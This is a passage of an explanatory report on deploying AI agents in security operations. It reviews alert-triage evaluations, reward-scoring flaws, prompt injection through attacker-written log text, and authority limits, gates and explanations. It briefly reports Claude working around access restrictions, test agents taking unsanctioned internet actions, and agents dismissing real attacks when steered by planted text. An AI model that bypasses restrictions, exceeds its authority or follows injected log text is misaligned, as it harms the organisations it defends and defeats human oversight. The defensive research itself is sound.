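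The difference in speed partly reflects which attacks each version contained, since each median covers only that version's successes. Neither version could help with 34 of the 73 attacks, because the software had raised no alert about them. The version with human review contained 32 of the other 39. The automatic version did worse largely because the model closed alerts about real attacks and nobody looked at them again. The simulated reviewers were slow but otherwise more dependable than real ones are likely to be.

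Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced wrongful actions from 2 to 1.3 a day. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, the total fell from about three to two, which is too small a difference to show that the stricter threshold helps.

Canale doesn't say which model supplied the verdicts for this test. Other tests on the same simulated days used Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, and Gemini 4. Flash-lite cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 2.7, and Gemini 4 cut them to 3.3. But flash-lite also closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. A SOC that judged either model only by its shorter queue would think the model had worked very well.

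### Letting rules decide first

Canale then put a policy gate in front of the model, so that rules decided which alerts the model could close. Rare and severe signals went straight to analysts, as did any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 judged the others and could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. This version also used better detection software, which linked signals from related people, machines and services.

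Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's verdict, so the other 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 lost none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. On three new periods generated after Canale had fixed the design, Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. The first result was therefore partly luck, although losing 4 of 128 detected attacks is still far better than losing 12 of 39.

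Most of the improvement came from the detection software. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37 percent of all attacks open with the simpler software and 67 percent with the better software, with the same number of false alarms. Without the limits on what it could close, it would have wrongly dismissed four more attacks over the three periods. Those limits address only wrongful dismissal. The figure of two wrongful containments a day comes from the earlier design, and the test of the new design didn't include automatic containment.

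Such rules also cannot help when an attack raises no alert. The company's detection rules had been tuned on 16 types of attack. The software found 113 of 128 attacks of those types, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types.

An agent could in principle look for such intrusions itself. In *SecRespond* (2026), 23 models examined disk copies from ten compromised machines and alerts from a security product. They reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alerts. No model found and repaired everything on any of the ten machines. An agent at the port that correctly explains the alert about server A may therefore still miss the account the intruder created elsewhere.

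### What the scoring rewards

Part of the trouble may come from how developers score agents in training. OpenSec gives 1 point for a correct containment and takes away half a point for a false one. It takes nothing away for a missed attack, so an agent that does nothing loses only the points it could have earned. If p is the probability that the target is the right one, the expected score from containing it is

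p − 0.5(1 − p)

This is positive whenever p is above one third, ignoring a small deduction for each step. An agent trained on this score would isolate a server that was probably healthy. The total penalty for each type of action is also capped at 1 point, so a third false isolation adds no penalty.

Barnes left a penalty for missed attacks out of the score because it would have favoured agents that isolate everything. But a small model trained on the score still made false containments in 70 percent of episodes and contained a correct target in only 47.5 percent. Barnes now suggests rewarding agents for checking evidence before they act. That would help only if the reward also depended on what the evidence showed.

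Canale's training score had the opposite fault. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If p is the probability of an attack, the expected score is 1 − 2p for closing the alert and 0.5p for sending it to a person. Closing therefore scores better whenever p is below 0.4, but few security teams would want to close an alert that had a nearly 40% chance of being an attack.

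After first learning from labelled examples, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts about types of attack missing from its training. After reinforcement learning with this score, it closed between 57 and 86 percent in four separate runs. Canale treats the score as a possible but unproven cause of the increase. With a penalty five times as large for closing an attack, the model closed 43 percent in one run and 70 percent in another. A second round of learning from labelled examples reduced wrongful closures to 13 percent.

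The port's threshold for isolating server A depends on whether a ship is at the quay, so a score with fixed points for each action can't represent it either.

### Searches that find nothing

An agent may also reach the wrong conclusion because it searched in the wrong place. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity through a log-search system. An agent received one alert at a time, chose its own searches, and then dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all using GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Some made one quick pass, while others searched repeatedly, voted among several attempts or checked their own answers. Each of the five dismissed at least 40.4 percent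 of the attack alerts.

Many of these errors followed empty searches. One design, ReAct, uses the result of each search to choose the next. It dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did. Across all five designs, 211 of the 602 wrongful dismissals came after investigations that found no records. An empty result does not rule out an attack. At the port, an agent that looked for file changes under the wrong account would find none, and might close the alert while the encryption continued.

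Dismissing an alert after finding nothing was correct 937 times in this test and wrong 211 times. It would be correct even more often in a real SOC, where attacks are rarer, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

Asking an agent to review its own decisions increased the number of wrong ones. In one design, the agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first design, the agent made most of its changes without any new evidence, so it was interpreting the same material differently.

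Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. The first searches for evidence and commits to a decision. The second challenges that decision after seeing the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning. A third then makes the final choice or asks for more searches. This agent may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the search has been thorough enough. AIDA treats a search that finds nothing as inconclusive.

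On the same alerts, AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attacks, or 7 of 225. It searched about twice as much before dismissing an alert as before passing one to analysts. Analysts received 18.4 percent of all alerts, compared with 8.5 to 14 percent for the other designs. The increase is modest, since 18 percent of the alerts came from the attack.

The searching seems to have mattered more than the challenge. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full procedure. The challenge and the final decision reduced false escalations from five to one, but the full procedure processed more than five times as much text as the first agent alone. In the main test, the third agent overturned 31 decisions, all of them escalations of harmless alerts, and never asked for another round of searches. Since the challenge mainly prevented false escalations,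 it could be more valuable for an agent that isolates servers than for AIDA, which only passes alerts to people.

There is good reason not to rely too heavily on the 3.1 percent, because the test contained little variety. Two detection rules, both triggered by failed web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated only those two kinds of alert would have caught all 220 with no false escalations, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false escalations, although nobody could have written that script without knowing the answers. AIDA missed all three alerts about another kind of scanning. In a second scenario, with a wider range of attacks and 337 alerts, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attacks with two false escalations. This is more reassuring, though 20 attacks is a small number.

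In the second scenario, AIDA missed an attack because the first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once, so it found only the alert it had started with. The other two agents accepted this incomplete evidence. AIDA's performance also depended heavily on the model. It did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1, but it caught only about 9 percent of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B.

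Some of the missing data is not in the logs. Tsegai and colleagues point out that certain alerts remain ambiguous until the agent can see account roles, a machine's purpose or approved maintenance, none of which their agents could see. At the port, giving the agent access to the change records might prevent more false containments than using a stronger model would.

### Evidence that the attacker helped to write

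An attacker writes some of the text that an agent must read. Logs record the usernames people type, the web addresses they request, and the names of files and programs, all of which an intruder can choose. The agent can't skip these entries because they are also evidence of the attack. A language model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text, and may treat words in the evidence as instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

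An attacker can plant text that makes an intrusion look like routine work, which may lead the agent to dismiss the alert. Planted text can also make a healthy server look compromised, and the agent may then take that server offline itself. An attacker could stop the port's cranes this way without reaching the systems that control them.

OpenSec plants misleading text in every scenario and counts the episodes in which an agent's command uses a name found only in that text. According to *frontier security agents lack restraint*, crude instructions led agents to use such a name in at most 7.5 percent of episodes. Text that resembled ordinary security material did so in 15 to 45 percent, with Opus 4.6 at 45 and Sonnet 4.6 at 42.5. The count may overstate the harm, because an agent that only searched the logs for the planted name would also be counted.

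Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text pushed an older and smaller model, GPT-4o mini, towards dismissal. Without defences, the text succeeded 26.6 percent of the time on average. Labelling the logged text as untrusted data lowered the success rate to 17.3 percent, adding a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 13.2 percent, and combining the labels with a fixed set of permitted answers lowered it to 11.8 percent.

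These averages include two kinds of planted text that almost never worked, so an attacker who chose a more effective kind would succeed more often. The most effective kind made the undefended model classify 68 percent of malicious log entries as harmless. That fell to 15 percent with the labels alone and 33 percent with the fixed set of answers, although the fixed answers had the best average. A model limited to fixed answers can still be influenced by the text it reads. When asked to recommend a response, the undefended model was led by planted text to advise no action on up to 39 percent of real attacks, compared with up to 20 percent with the fixed answers.

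Filtering suspicious text can also remove information the SOC needs. A malicious web address should not influence a summary of the incident, but the port must keep the address to block it. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) therefore varies the defence with the task. When the agent extracts addresses to block, the software preserves them and records where they came from. When the agent recommends a response, the software removes text that looks like instructions and blocks high-risk actions unless the agent cites at least two separate sources.

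Researchers tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 64 attacked cases per task. To isolate the effect of the text planted by the attacker, they counted the cases that a model got right without it and wrong with it. For ratings of an alert's severity, this happened in 19 to 25 percent of cases without a defence and in 2 to 6 percent with one. For response recommendations, the rates were 6 to 13 percent without the defence and 0 to 5 percent with it. The defence depends on handwritten rules, some of which override the model's severity rating, so it may work less well against attacks that the researchers didn't foresee. Asking for two sources also helps only if the attacker can't write to both, so two logs from the same compromised server don't count as independent evidence.

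Fixed tests can make a model look safer than it is, because real attackers change their text when it fails. In Canale, a second model wrote the planted text and tried again after receiving only the verdict. Planted instructions had rarely worked, but plausible explanations of the activity often did. Among the attacks that flash-lite had not already dismissed, this method got 22 percent dismissed at the first attempt and 56 percent within eight. For Gemini 4, the figure was 17 percent at the first attempt, with no further successes in the next three. The rules on risk and confidence reduced the totals from 56 to 30 percent for flash-lite and from 17 to 8 percent for Gemini 4. Most attempts led the model to call the activity malicious, so an attacker who keeps trying may attract attention.

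The complete design, with rules in front of Gemini 4, missed none of the seven attacks on which Canale tried this method. In two cases the planted text got the targeted alert closed, but each of those attacks had also raised an alert that the attacker could not write to. For the migration, the port should likewise make an agent get confirmation from somewhere the intruder can't write, such as a change system with separate accounts or a telephone call to the administrators, before it accepts that the renaming on server A is approved work.

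## What may the system do without asking?

An agent that mistakes a migration for an attack can stop the port's cranes only if it can isolate server A. The port can therefore limit the damage from such mistakes by deciding in advance which actions the system may take alone. Several researchers describe this decision as a level of autonomy, an idea that comes from self-driving cars.

### One level for a whole system

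*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) rates whole systems from 0 to 5. At level 0 a professional works without tools, and at level 1 the professional uses tools but makes every decision. At level 2 a language model helps with planning. At level 3 the system carries out whole sequences of steps in well-defined cases, and at level 4 it attempts the full job under human oversight. A level 5 system would need no people under any conditions, and no system has reached that level.

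The scale mainly concerns penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches wanted to stop companies from calling a product autonomous when people still check its work, because buyers who believe the claim may reduce their oversight. One company said its testing tool needed no human input, but its security team reviewed the tool's findings before submitting them.

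The port can use the scale to judge such claims, but not to decide what the system may do without asking. The scale groups all defence under one ability, "mitigate", which covers both blocking one connection and disconnecting the whole port. It also describes only what a system is capable of doing without help.

*Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes three levels of authority for the system. The paper comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and is mainly about ships and aircraft. At the low level, the system keeps logs and may do nothing that could interfere with operations. At the medium level, it makes some limited changes alone and asks a person to approve others. At the high level, it makes high-stakes decisions and can change its own response rules. The owner sets the level according to how much risk the owner will accept, and can let it vary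 with the system's measured health. Many organisations would probably choose the medium level, which leaves open which actions need approval.

In TNO's demonstration, what the system may do without asking depends on the action. Its OpPic application, inspired by naval radar and air traffic control, shows a user the picture needed to steer a vehicle. A primary component produces a detailed picture and an alternate produces a simpler one. TNO's software regularly restarts each component from a clean copy, which removes any malware in its memory. Restarting one of several identical web servers does little harm, because the others take over. But restarting the primary component could remove the picture while the user is steering, so the software first switches to the alternate, after a countdown that the user can postpone or cut short. If the user has already chosen the alternate, the alternate's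 restart has to wait, because that choice suggests something is wrong with the primary.

The right amount of autonomy for a restart depends on the component and on what the user is doing. The same would apply to restarting server A and one of the port's web servers. OpPic illustrates six design principles: awareness of the mission and its risks, functions that adapt to risk, defence at every level from component to network, regular return to a known secure state, proportional response, and as much autonomy as the owner's risk tolerance allows. Finner and colleagues show how some of these principles could work together but don't measure how well they stop attacks.

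### Authority for each kind of action

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) separates an agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). The matrix has a row for each security workflow in which a mistake would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who answers for its actions, and where a person can approve, override or reverse them. It also records what harm remains possible, which events would reopen the decision, and the row's expiry date.

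Zeltser's summary for the training company SANS divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. An agent that removes phishing messages might read every mailbox on its own but need a person's approval for each deletion. If it moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead, it can handle routine removals alone. Making the action easier to undo lets the organisation work faster without trusting the agent's judgement more. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also avoids a single scale by combining three kinds of data access with three levels of independence.

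Zeltser wants agents to earn more autonomy through their record and to lose it after mistakes. A change of model should also reopen the decision about autonomy, because the earlier version earned the record. Even a perfect record is weak evidence if it is short. If the port's agent proposed 30 isolations and all 30 were right, the port could be 95 percent confident only that the agent's error rate was below about 10 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 percent would take about 300 correct proposals in a row, and few ports isolate that many servers.

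A level for each kind of action can still be too coarse. Isolating a receptionist's laptop and isolating server A are both "write" actions, and the harm from isolating server A depends on whether a ship is at the quay. The port could add more rows, but software can enforce them only if their conditions are precise.

### SecODD's allowed combinations

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a self-driving car may drive itself. They define the authority of a security agent as

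allowed set ⊆ A × T × D × P

Here A stands for classes of asset, T for time windows, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for response actions. The × signs mean every combination of the four, and ⊆ means that the organisation allows only some of them. With five classes of asset, four time windows, three levels of sensitivity and eight actions, the port would have 480 combinations. The port might allow the agent to isolate a laptop with no sensitive data on an ordinary night, but not to isolate server A during a migration.

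Separate lists of permitted assets and permitted actions would be less precise. If the port listed laptops and server A as assets, and blocking and isolation as actions, it would unintentionally allow the agent to isolate server A.

In an example for a large company, Kang and colleagues let an agent observe, raise alerts, slow traffic and isolate single machines. The machines must not be in production use, and the agent must act outside any maintenance or migration window. Isolating a customer-facing service needs two approvals, and work involving sensitive personal data needs permission in advance. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only recommend actions.

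The organisation can also define temporary exceptions. For instance, it might let the agent isolate a production server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the agent's software unmodified. This exception would be risky at the port, because the migration itself could trigger it.

At any moment, the agent is in one of four control states.

| Control state | What the agent may do | Example at the port |
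|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions for a person to approve | Recommend isolating server A |
| Reversible automatic | Act alone if rollback fits within a set time | Isolate an office laptop |
| High-impact automatic | Take serious actions that people authorised in advance and must review afterwards | Isolate server A when the quay is empty |
| Halt | Nothing beyond a minimal, low-risk set of functions | Leave the network to the SOC |

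Events such as an alarm, a human override or a failed software update can move the agent from one state to another.

Kang and colleagues also want organisations to measure whether a person could step in. They define the intervention probability as the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within a set time, given the agent's control state and the moment. An organisation can estimate it from records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override worked and who was on call. Suppose the port allows five minutes for an override, and staff succeed in 48 of 50 daytime drills and 11 of 20 night drills. The estimated probability is then 0.96 during the day and 0.55 at night. Kang and colleagues require 95 percent of overrides to arrive in time, so the port would meet the requirement only during the day.

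The port can't solve this just by limiting the agent to recommendations at night, because there may be nobody to read them. It could pay for someone to be on call, or allow the agent to take a few narrow actions that would do little harm if nobody corrected them until morning.

After an incident, a score indicates how far responsibility points to the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the allowed set) + β × (1 − intervention probability) + γ × (1 if the organisation broke a safe-harbour condition)

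The organisation's policy sets the weights α, β and γ. The safe harbour consists of seven conditions: a written allowed set, human approval and review, independent testing, tamper-evident logs, prompt safety updates, rehearsed overrides and rollbacks, and incident reports. Meeting them is evidence of care but gives no legal immunity. With all weights at 1, a daytime action outside the allowed set would score 1.04 if the port had met all seven conditions. Investigators can use the score to identify the records they need, but it doesn't measure damages.

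### A false ransomware alarm

One of SecODD's two test scenarios closely resembles the port's problem. An agent sees files being renamed in bulk on a critical application server, so it isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account that the server's software uses. But the renaming is part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service.

Kang and colleagues then audit the response, placing the agent in the reversible automatic state. They find that its action was outside the allowed set because the organisation had not put the migration window into the agent's rules. The other three checks pass: the records are complete enough, a person could have intervened in time, and the organisation had rehearsed the rollback. They assign most of the responsibility to the organisation for failing to pass on its change records. They also question the supplier's detection data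 and the infrastructure provider's delivery of logs.

Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to giving advice whenever change records are missing, and would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. They would also suspend its authority to act automatically after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical asset. These changes are sensible, but an intruder who cut off the change records could stop the agent from acting. The port should treat the loss of those records as a possible attack and call someone.

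The audit may also be too lenient. Kang and colleagues' example of a high-impact action is freezing a software account on a critical service, yet they classify this whole response as reversible. Two people would have had to approve a high-impact action on an account, so the check on human intervention might have failed. An organisation should classify a response by its most serious step.

In the other scenario, clocks drift apart after maintenance, and many users' time-based login codes stop working. An agent with too much authority mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. The check on human intervention does fail in this scenario, because the agent alerts people only after it has acted. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to revoke all credentials at once and have it use narrower measures, such as limiting login attempts or blocking their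 source.

Both evaluations are illustrations based on invented scenarios, whose assumptions determine which cases pass or fail. Kang and colleagues have no measurements from a working SOC. Nobody yet knows how many false containments SecODD would prevent or how often it would delay a correct response.

### Enforcing the limits

The port could put its allowed set in the agent's instructions, but a model might not follow them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on what it could reach. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.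 The cases are good evidence that a restriction can fail when the agent has another way to reach the same result, but they don't show how often an agent in a SOC would exceed its authority.

An agent can exceed its authority without bypassing any security control. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The test environment worked as designed, but it let the agents do more than the testers had intended. The port would make the same mistake if it gave an agent an administrator's password and relied on an instruction to keep it away from the cranes.

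A policy gate outside the model closes this gap. The agent sends the gate a request naming the action, the target and the supporting evidence. Before deciding, the gate looks up the asset's class, the data it holds, the time and any planned changes. It should get this information from systems that neither the agent nor an intruder on server A can alter. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies recommend checking authority again for every request, because an attacker can exploit permission checked only at startup. They also recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval.

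Limits on an agent's actions must be based on the actions' effects. If only the command "isolate server A" is blocked, the agent could still cut the server off by disabling its network port or rewriting a firewall rule. Designers therefore need to list every tool that could produce the same result, or give the agent only a few commands with known effects.

Anthropic also uses a learned classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier might recognise a workaround that no rule covers, but it can make mistakes, so the port should use one in addition to fixed rules.

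The agent should have no standing password for the port's machines, because it could use one to bypass the gate. When the gate approves a request, other software can issue a credential that works only for that action on that machine and expires after a few minutes. An intruder who takes over the agent would then gain far less access than a permanent administrator account would give.

The gate should also limit how many actions the agent can take. A limit of five an hour would stop an agent with a faulty rule from isolating 200 machines before anyone noticed, though it wouldn't prevent occasional wrongful containments like those in Canale's simulation. The limit must cover all the agents together, or an agent that can start others could exceed it. A person should be able to grant an exception quickly, because a real attack may spread to more than five machines in an hour.

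Kang and colleagues require a written rollback procedure that covers dependencies, the order of recovery and how to check the result, and staff must rehearse it. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act automatically until a new test succeeds. At the port, staff should time the rehearsal until the cranes are receiving schedules again, which may be well after server A is back on the network. They should also confirm that they can reconnect the server without using a login system that the isolation has cut off.

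To find out what went wrong, investigators need records that the agent can't change. The Australian Centre and its partners describe a case in which someone asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. A tamper-evident log can give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so a later change breaks the sequence. Kang and colleagues also recommend sending high-impact records through a one-way channel to storage that the agent can't rewrite. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 percent of organisations let AI agents act without a person's sign-off, but only 49 percent can audit every action.

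Finally, a qualified operator needs at least two independent ways to halt the agent. At the port, an analyst might press a button on the SOC's console, or a network engineer might cut the agent's connection to the gate. Two buttons that depend on the same login server would not be independent. Halting the agent doesn't undo its actions, so if it has just isolated server A, someone still has to decide whether to reconnect it.

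### A sample grant for the port

The following grant is invented. It names the head of the SOC as the accountable person, starts on 7 December 2026 and expires on 7 March 2027.

| Action | When and under what conditions | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, alerts and change records | Any time | The agent acts alone |
| Isolate an office laptop | Two independent signs of attack; at most five an hour | The agent acts alone; an analyst reviews within an hour |
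| Disable one ordinary staff account | Two independent signs of attack; at most three an hour | The agent acts alone; an analyst reviews within an hour |
| Block server A's connection to shared storage | Two independent signs of attack; no approved change under way | The agent acts alone; an analyst reviews within an hour |
| Isolate server A after copying its memory | As above, with no ship at the quay or due within two hours | The agent acts alone and alerts the SOC and the terminal's duty manager |
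| Isolate server A at any other time | Any evidence | The SOC supervisor and the duty manager must both approve |
| Open customs or staff files; disable an administrator's or software account | Any evidence | The SOC supervisor and the owner of the data or account must both approve |
| Delete files or logs, disable all accounts or change this grant | Never | The gate refuses |

For every action in the table, at least one sign of attack must come from a source that nobody using the affected machine or account can write to. Copies of server A's memory go only to an encrypted evidence store, since they may contain customs data. If an action isn't in the table, the gate refers it to the SOC supervisor. If the gate can't read the change records or the ship schedule, the agent may only make recommendations about server A. The head of the SOC must review the grant after a change of model, a failed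 rollback rehearsal or a second false containment in the same quarter.

On the night of the migration, the gate finds the change record and allows the agent only to recommend a response. If the administrators forgot to file a record, the bulk renaming counts as one sign of attack. The agent then tests the renamed files, which open normally, so it has no second sign and must ask a person. In a real ransomware attack with a ship at the quay, the agent can block the connection at once while it seeks approval to isolate the server. The earlier comparison of expected losses also favored blocking once a ship had berthed.

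The grant works badly if ransomware strikes during an approved migration, because the agent can't touch server A while the ransomware encrypts files. The port could reduce this risk by having someone on call for every migration, which would cost much less than staffing every night.

### Where a grant can fail

Two permitted actions can do serious harm together. In the earlier example with a standby machine for crane scheduling, isolating server A alone has only a 0.07 probability of harming the port's mission, and isolating the standby alone does no harm. Isolating both raises the probability to 0.59. A gate that checks each request separately could approve both.

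The gate should therefore calculate the combined effect of each new action and everything already out of service, including machines that staff have disconnected. It must also handle requests one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each get permission to take a machine out of service while the other's machine still appeared available.

Small risks can also add up. If ten actions each have an independent 5 percent chance of interrupting unloading, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Limiting the number of actions is only a rough control on the total risk, since acting on ten laptops may matter less than acting on one server. The port could also limit total calculated harm, but that limit would be only as reliable as the dependency graph behind the calculation.

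A reversible action avoids lasting harm only if the port can notice a mistake, decide to correct it and finish the rollback before its work suffers. If that takes 52 minutes, a printed crane schedule covering three hours is enough to keep the port working, but one covering 30 minutes would run out first. SecODD measures recovery time from the start of the rollback, so an organisation could pass the test after leaving customers without a service for six hours. The port should instead measure it from the moment the agent acts.

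Some actions have immediate effects that reversing the command won't undo. Disabling a stolen account may warn the intruder, and restarting a server may lose unsaved work. These actions need their own conditions for use without approval, even if staff can reverse the command quickly.

Unforeseen emergencies are harder. Suppose an attack has cut the port's telephones, and malware is moving from the office network towards the cranes' control system, which the grant doesn't mention. The gate refers the agent's request to a supervisor whom nobody can reach. An agent that could extend its own authority might stop the malware, but an intruder could then fake an emergency to gain the same power.

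*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* examines how people must make decisions earlier when defence is too fast for them to authorise each action. At the port, staff could prepare one emergency action, such as cutting the link between the office network and the cranes. They would have to test whether the cranes can work without that link and choose a trigger that an intruder can't easily imitate. When people are available, a supervisor could extend the permission for an hour and log the reason.

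An emergency may also call for less intervention. Finner and colleagues give the example of keeping an important radar running even though an attacker has probably compromised it. At the port, a supervisor might leave an infected scheduling server connected until the crew had secured a dangerous load. The agent must not treat that decision as a fault to correct, so the supervisor needs to be able to suspend responses as well as approve them.

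## What must the system explain, and to whom?

When the port's agent asks to isolate server A, the SOC supervisor has a few minutes to approve or refuse. If the supervisor approves, the terminal's duty manager has to deal with the idle cranes. Months later, an investigator may have to judge whether the decision was reasonable. All three need an explanation of this decision, but a single text would serve them badly.

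### What each reader needs

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) draws on 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations center, where two researchers worked as analysts and introduced an AI assistant. A human analyst has to close each case and is responsible for the decision, even if the AI supplied wrong information. Anyone who approves a response therefore needs reasons they can check in the time available.

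Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. During triage, the quick first sorting of alerts, analysts wanted a short summary of the evidence and clear next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of how much each input had counted. They also wanted context from their own organisation, such as a machine's value and normal behaviour, which one analyst said a popular detection product lacked. These are preferences, and they can be a poor guide because participants were willing to accept a less accurate AI if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported.

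The survey and interviews covered security staff, so they reveal little about what a duty manager needs. The manager has to know which ships and cranes the response will affect, and for how long. The table lists what the port might give each reader.

| Content | Approver in the SOC | Duty manager | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and gaps | The strongest facts, and what nobody has checked | Whether staff have confirmed the attack | Every search and its result, including empty ones |
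| Affected tasks | Whether a ship is at the quay | Which work stops, and any way around it | The dependency graph and ship schedule used that night |
| Rejected options | The closest alternative, and why it is worse | Any less disruptive option, and its added risk | All the options, with their estimates |
| Uncertainty | The chance of an attack, and the level at which the choice would change | The range of likely delays | The source of each probability |
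| Authority | Who must approve | Who can stop or reverse the action | The rule that the policy gate applied, and who approved |
| Rollback | The steps, and who can take them | When the cranes will have schedules again | When rollback began and ended, and whether it worked |

The explanation given to an investigator must come from records made at the time and kept in the tamper-evident log, because a dependency graph from six months later may contain a link that nobody knew about during the incident. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) also recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before approving an action. This could show whether the approver saw a warning, but it may also change how people decide. *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification* (Singh and Mulgund) found that expected scrutiny affects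 when analysts override an AI. A supervisor who fears blame may choose the response that is easiest to justify.

### A sample explanation

The following request is invented. A ship is at the quay, and the agent has already used its authority to block server A's connection to shared storage.

> At 02:26, the agent requested approval to isolate server A. The SOC supervisor and the terminal's duty manager must both approve. Server A is probably encrypting files (90 percent). It has renamed 4,100 files since 02:05, and 19 of the 20 tested will not open. The storage system's own log shows the same changes. The change system lists no approved work tonight, but nobody has reached the administrators. The agent blocked the storage connection at 02:14, but at 02:22 server A began changing shared files again by another route. Disabling one account would probably not stop this, because the renaming has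 used two. Isolation has a 66 percent chance of stopping unloading and a 20 percent chance of making the ship miss its departure. These figures assume that the crane crews have no printed schedule. Could the duty manager please check whether they do? The agent has copied the server's memory. To undo the isolation, the network engineer reconnects server A from the switch console. In the last rehearsal, the cranes had their schedules back after 25 minutes.

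The supervisor can open one of the damaged files and read the storage log. The duty manager can correct the estimate by checking whether a printed schedule exists. Each sentence also needs a link to its source, so the investigator can trace the 66 percent to the dependency graph.

### Explanations that come from the calculation

Some explanations only report the steps that produced the choice. Motzek and Möller argue that a commander can use an estimate that a mission has a 37 percent chance of being affected, but can learn very little from a bare optimisation score. If software scored isolation at 6.2 and blocking at 7.9, the duty manager could see which option it ranked first, but not whether 6.2 meant a short delay or a closed port.

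In *Context- and bias-free probabilistic mission impact assessment*, Motzek and Möller (2017) identify four problems with scores. Experts need training in the scoring system before they can supply its inputs, and they may have to judge matters outside their field. Readers need earlier results for comparison before they can interpret a score. Someone also has to check the scores against real outcomes, because the numbers have no meaning of their own. Readers can interpret a probability without earlier results if the explanation names the harm, as the sample does.

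The port can also trace the 66 percent chance that unloading stops through its dependency graph. If a printed schedule removes the risk that comes through crane scheduling, the chance falls to 8 percent while the schedule lasts. The duty manager can therefore see that the estimate depends on whether the port has such a schedule.

An explanation of this kind describes the calculation exactly, including its mistakes. If the graph lacks the link between server A and the cranes, the explanation will leave the cranes out too.

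### Explanations fitted to a learned policy

A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually stores its decision rule in thousands or millions of numbers that people can't interpret, so researchers fit an explanation afterwards. One common method uses Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

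Suppose a detector puts the chance of an attack on server A at 0.1 with no information, 0.3 given only the renaming, 0.2 given only the absence of a change record, and 0.8 given both.

| Order | Added by the renaming | Added by the missing change record |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming first | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Missing record first | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8, but they do not show that neither piece of information raises the estimate much without the other. They also explain only why the detector suspects an attack. To explain why a policy ranks isolation above blocking, engineers would have to apply the method to the difference between the policy's scores for the two actions.

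A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output, such as "with an approved change record, the detector would have rated this as harmless". An analyst can quickly check whether such a record exists. The explanation is not advice, since filing a change record would not stop ransomware.

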